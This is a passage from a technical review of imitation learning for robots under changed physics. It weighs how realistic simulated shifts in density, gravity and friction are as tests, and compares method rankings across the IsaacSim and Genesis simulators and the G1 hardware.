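Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that ODRL mainly tests transfer between simulators and that several changes may occur together in the real world. The effect of combined changes can't be predicted by simply adding up the results of single changes. For example, a movement that uses 55% of a motor's maximum torque stays feasible if a payload raises the requirement to 82%, or if overheating limits the motor to 80%, but not if both happen.

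Changes can also cancel each other out. Half gravity roughly halves the torque needed for the slow-motion gait, and double density raises it back to about the expert's original torque. The combination therefore needs less torque than double density alone. With double density and double gravity, following the same path takes four times the original torque.

Testing combinations of changes would take much more computation. Pairing every level of one kind of change with every level of another would add 148 tasks to ODRL's 20 for each walking robot, and combining three or more changes would add still more.

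Some of the levels are also hard to match with anything real. In one of Cao and colleagues' simulated tests, the learner's feet have a friction coefficient of 24.9, compared with Walker2d's usual 0.9. If this is also the coefficient of the contact, the foot can push almost parallel to the ground, at 88 degrees from the vertical, without slipping. A test at this setting can show whether a method copes with an extreme change, but not how it would perform on an ordinary floor.

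The choice of demonstrator also makes the tests less realistic. An expert trained by reinforcement learning has optimised the same return that researchers use to score the learner, and on robots such as Hopper that return barely penalises maximum torque. People don't move to maximise a simulator's reward, and they have reasons to avoid extreme effort, such as fatigue and the risk of injury. Human demonstrations may therefore leave more torque in reserve, which would make the double-density tests too pessimistic, or they may involve movements that a weak robot can't perform.

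These tests also let the learner practise for far longer than a physical robot could. Desai and colleagues object that I2L needs millions of interactions with the real world. Cao and colleagues' imitation stage took about 70 million steps in the MuJoCo tests, or six and a half days of uninterrupted movement at Hopper's 0.008 seconds per step. The practical solution is to practise in a simulation of the learner, as Gao and colleagues did. This leaves two gaps, one between the person and the simulated robot and one between the simulated and physical robots. The I2L and AILO tests cover only the first.

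### Why a single known change is still useful

On a physical robot, motor delays, incorrect mass estimates and sensor noise all occur at once, so when a policy fails, it can be hard to tell which is responsible. In a simulator, researchers can change only the density and compare the result with one at altered gravity. This lets them distinguish a shortage of torque from a flight path that no torque can produce. ASAP's results on the G1 show that correcting the ankles helped, but they don't identify the physical cause.

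Simulated changes are also easy to adjust in size and to repeat. Researchers can run the same robot at 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times its original mass, with as many random seeds as their computing resources allow. Doing this with the G1 would have required many more motions from robots that were already overheating and breaking. Desai and colleagues point out that they can also train a comparison policy directly in the altered environment for millions of steps. This provides the reference return, which would be very hard to estimate on hardware.

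Many of the changes have real counterparts, at least in kind. Extra torso mass resembles a payload, higher joint friction resembles a worn or stiff joint, and lower contact friction resembles a slippery floor. Lyu and colleagues justify their selection by saying that such shifts are common. In their HalfCheetah tests, Cao and colleagues reduce the force available at the front or back joints, which resembles a robot with weak motors.

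The levels could be made more realistic while keeping these advantages. Based on ANYmal's design files, one level could test mass errors of around 20%. Another could use its motor data to simulate a delayed and imperfect torque response. Each would still be a single, known change that other researchers could reproduce.

### Do the winners in simulation also win on hardware?

If an altered simulator is a realistic test, methods should rank in roughly the same order in it as on a physical robot. To check this, researchers would need to run several methods on both. The experiments by Cao, Gao and their colleagues allow only a partial comparison.

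Cao and colleagues compared the same four methods on simulated walking robots and on the physical arm, and their own method came first on every robot. Judging by the reported p-values, the runner-up was GAIL on Walker2d and Hopper, and ID-Feas, an earlier feasibility method, on Swimmer, HalfCheetah and the arm. Because the arm had a different task from the walking robots, these results are weak evidence about altered physics in particular.

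Gao and colleagues ran only two policies on the physical G1, and ASAP beat the original policy there, as it did in simulation on the same measure. Their simulator results are a warning against relying on a single test environment, however. These are the average position errors on the hardest motions:

| Policy | IsaacSim | Genesis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 148 mm | 175 mm |
| Retrained with fitted parameters | 165 mm | 186 mm |
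| Retrained with DeltaDynamics | 137 mm | 190 mm |
| Retrained with ASAP | 129 mm | 129 mm |

ASAP came first in both simulators, but DeltaDynamics fell from second place in IsaacSim to last in Genesis. The differences among the bottom three in Genesis are small compared with the spread between runs, so their exact order is uncertain. The ranking also depends on the measure. DeltaDynamics had the second-best position error in IsaacSim but the lowest success rate on hard motions, completing 67% of them while the other three policies completed all of them. If a method's rank can change this much between two simulators of the same robot, its rank under one altered parameter is weak evidence of how it will perform on a physical robot.
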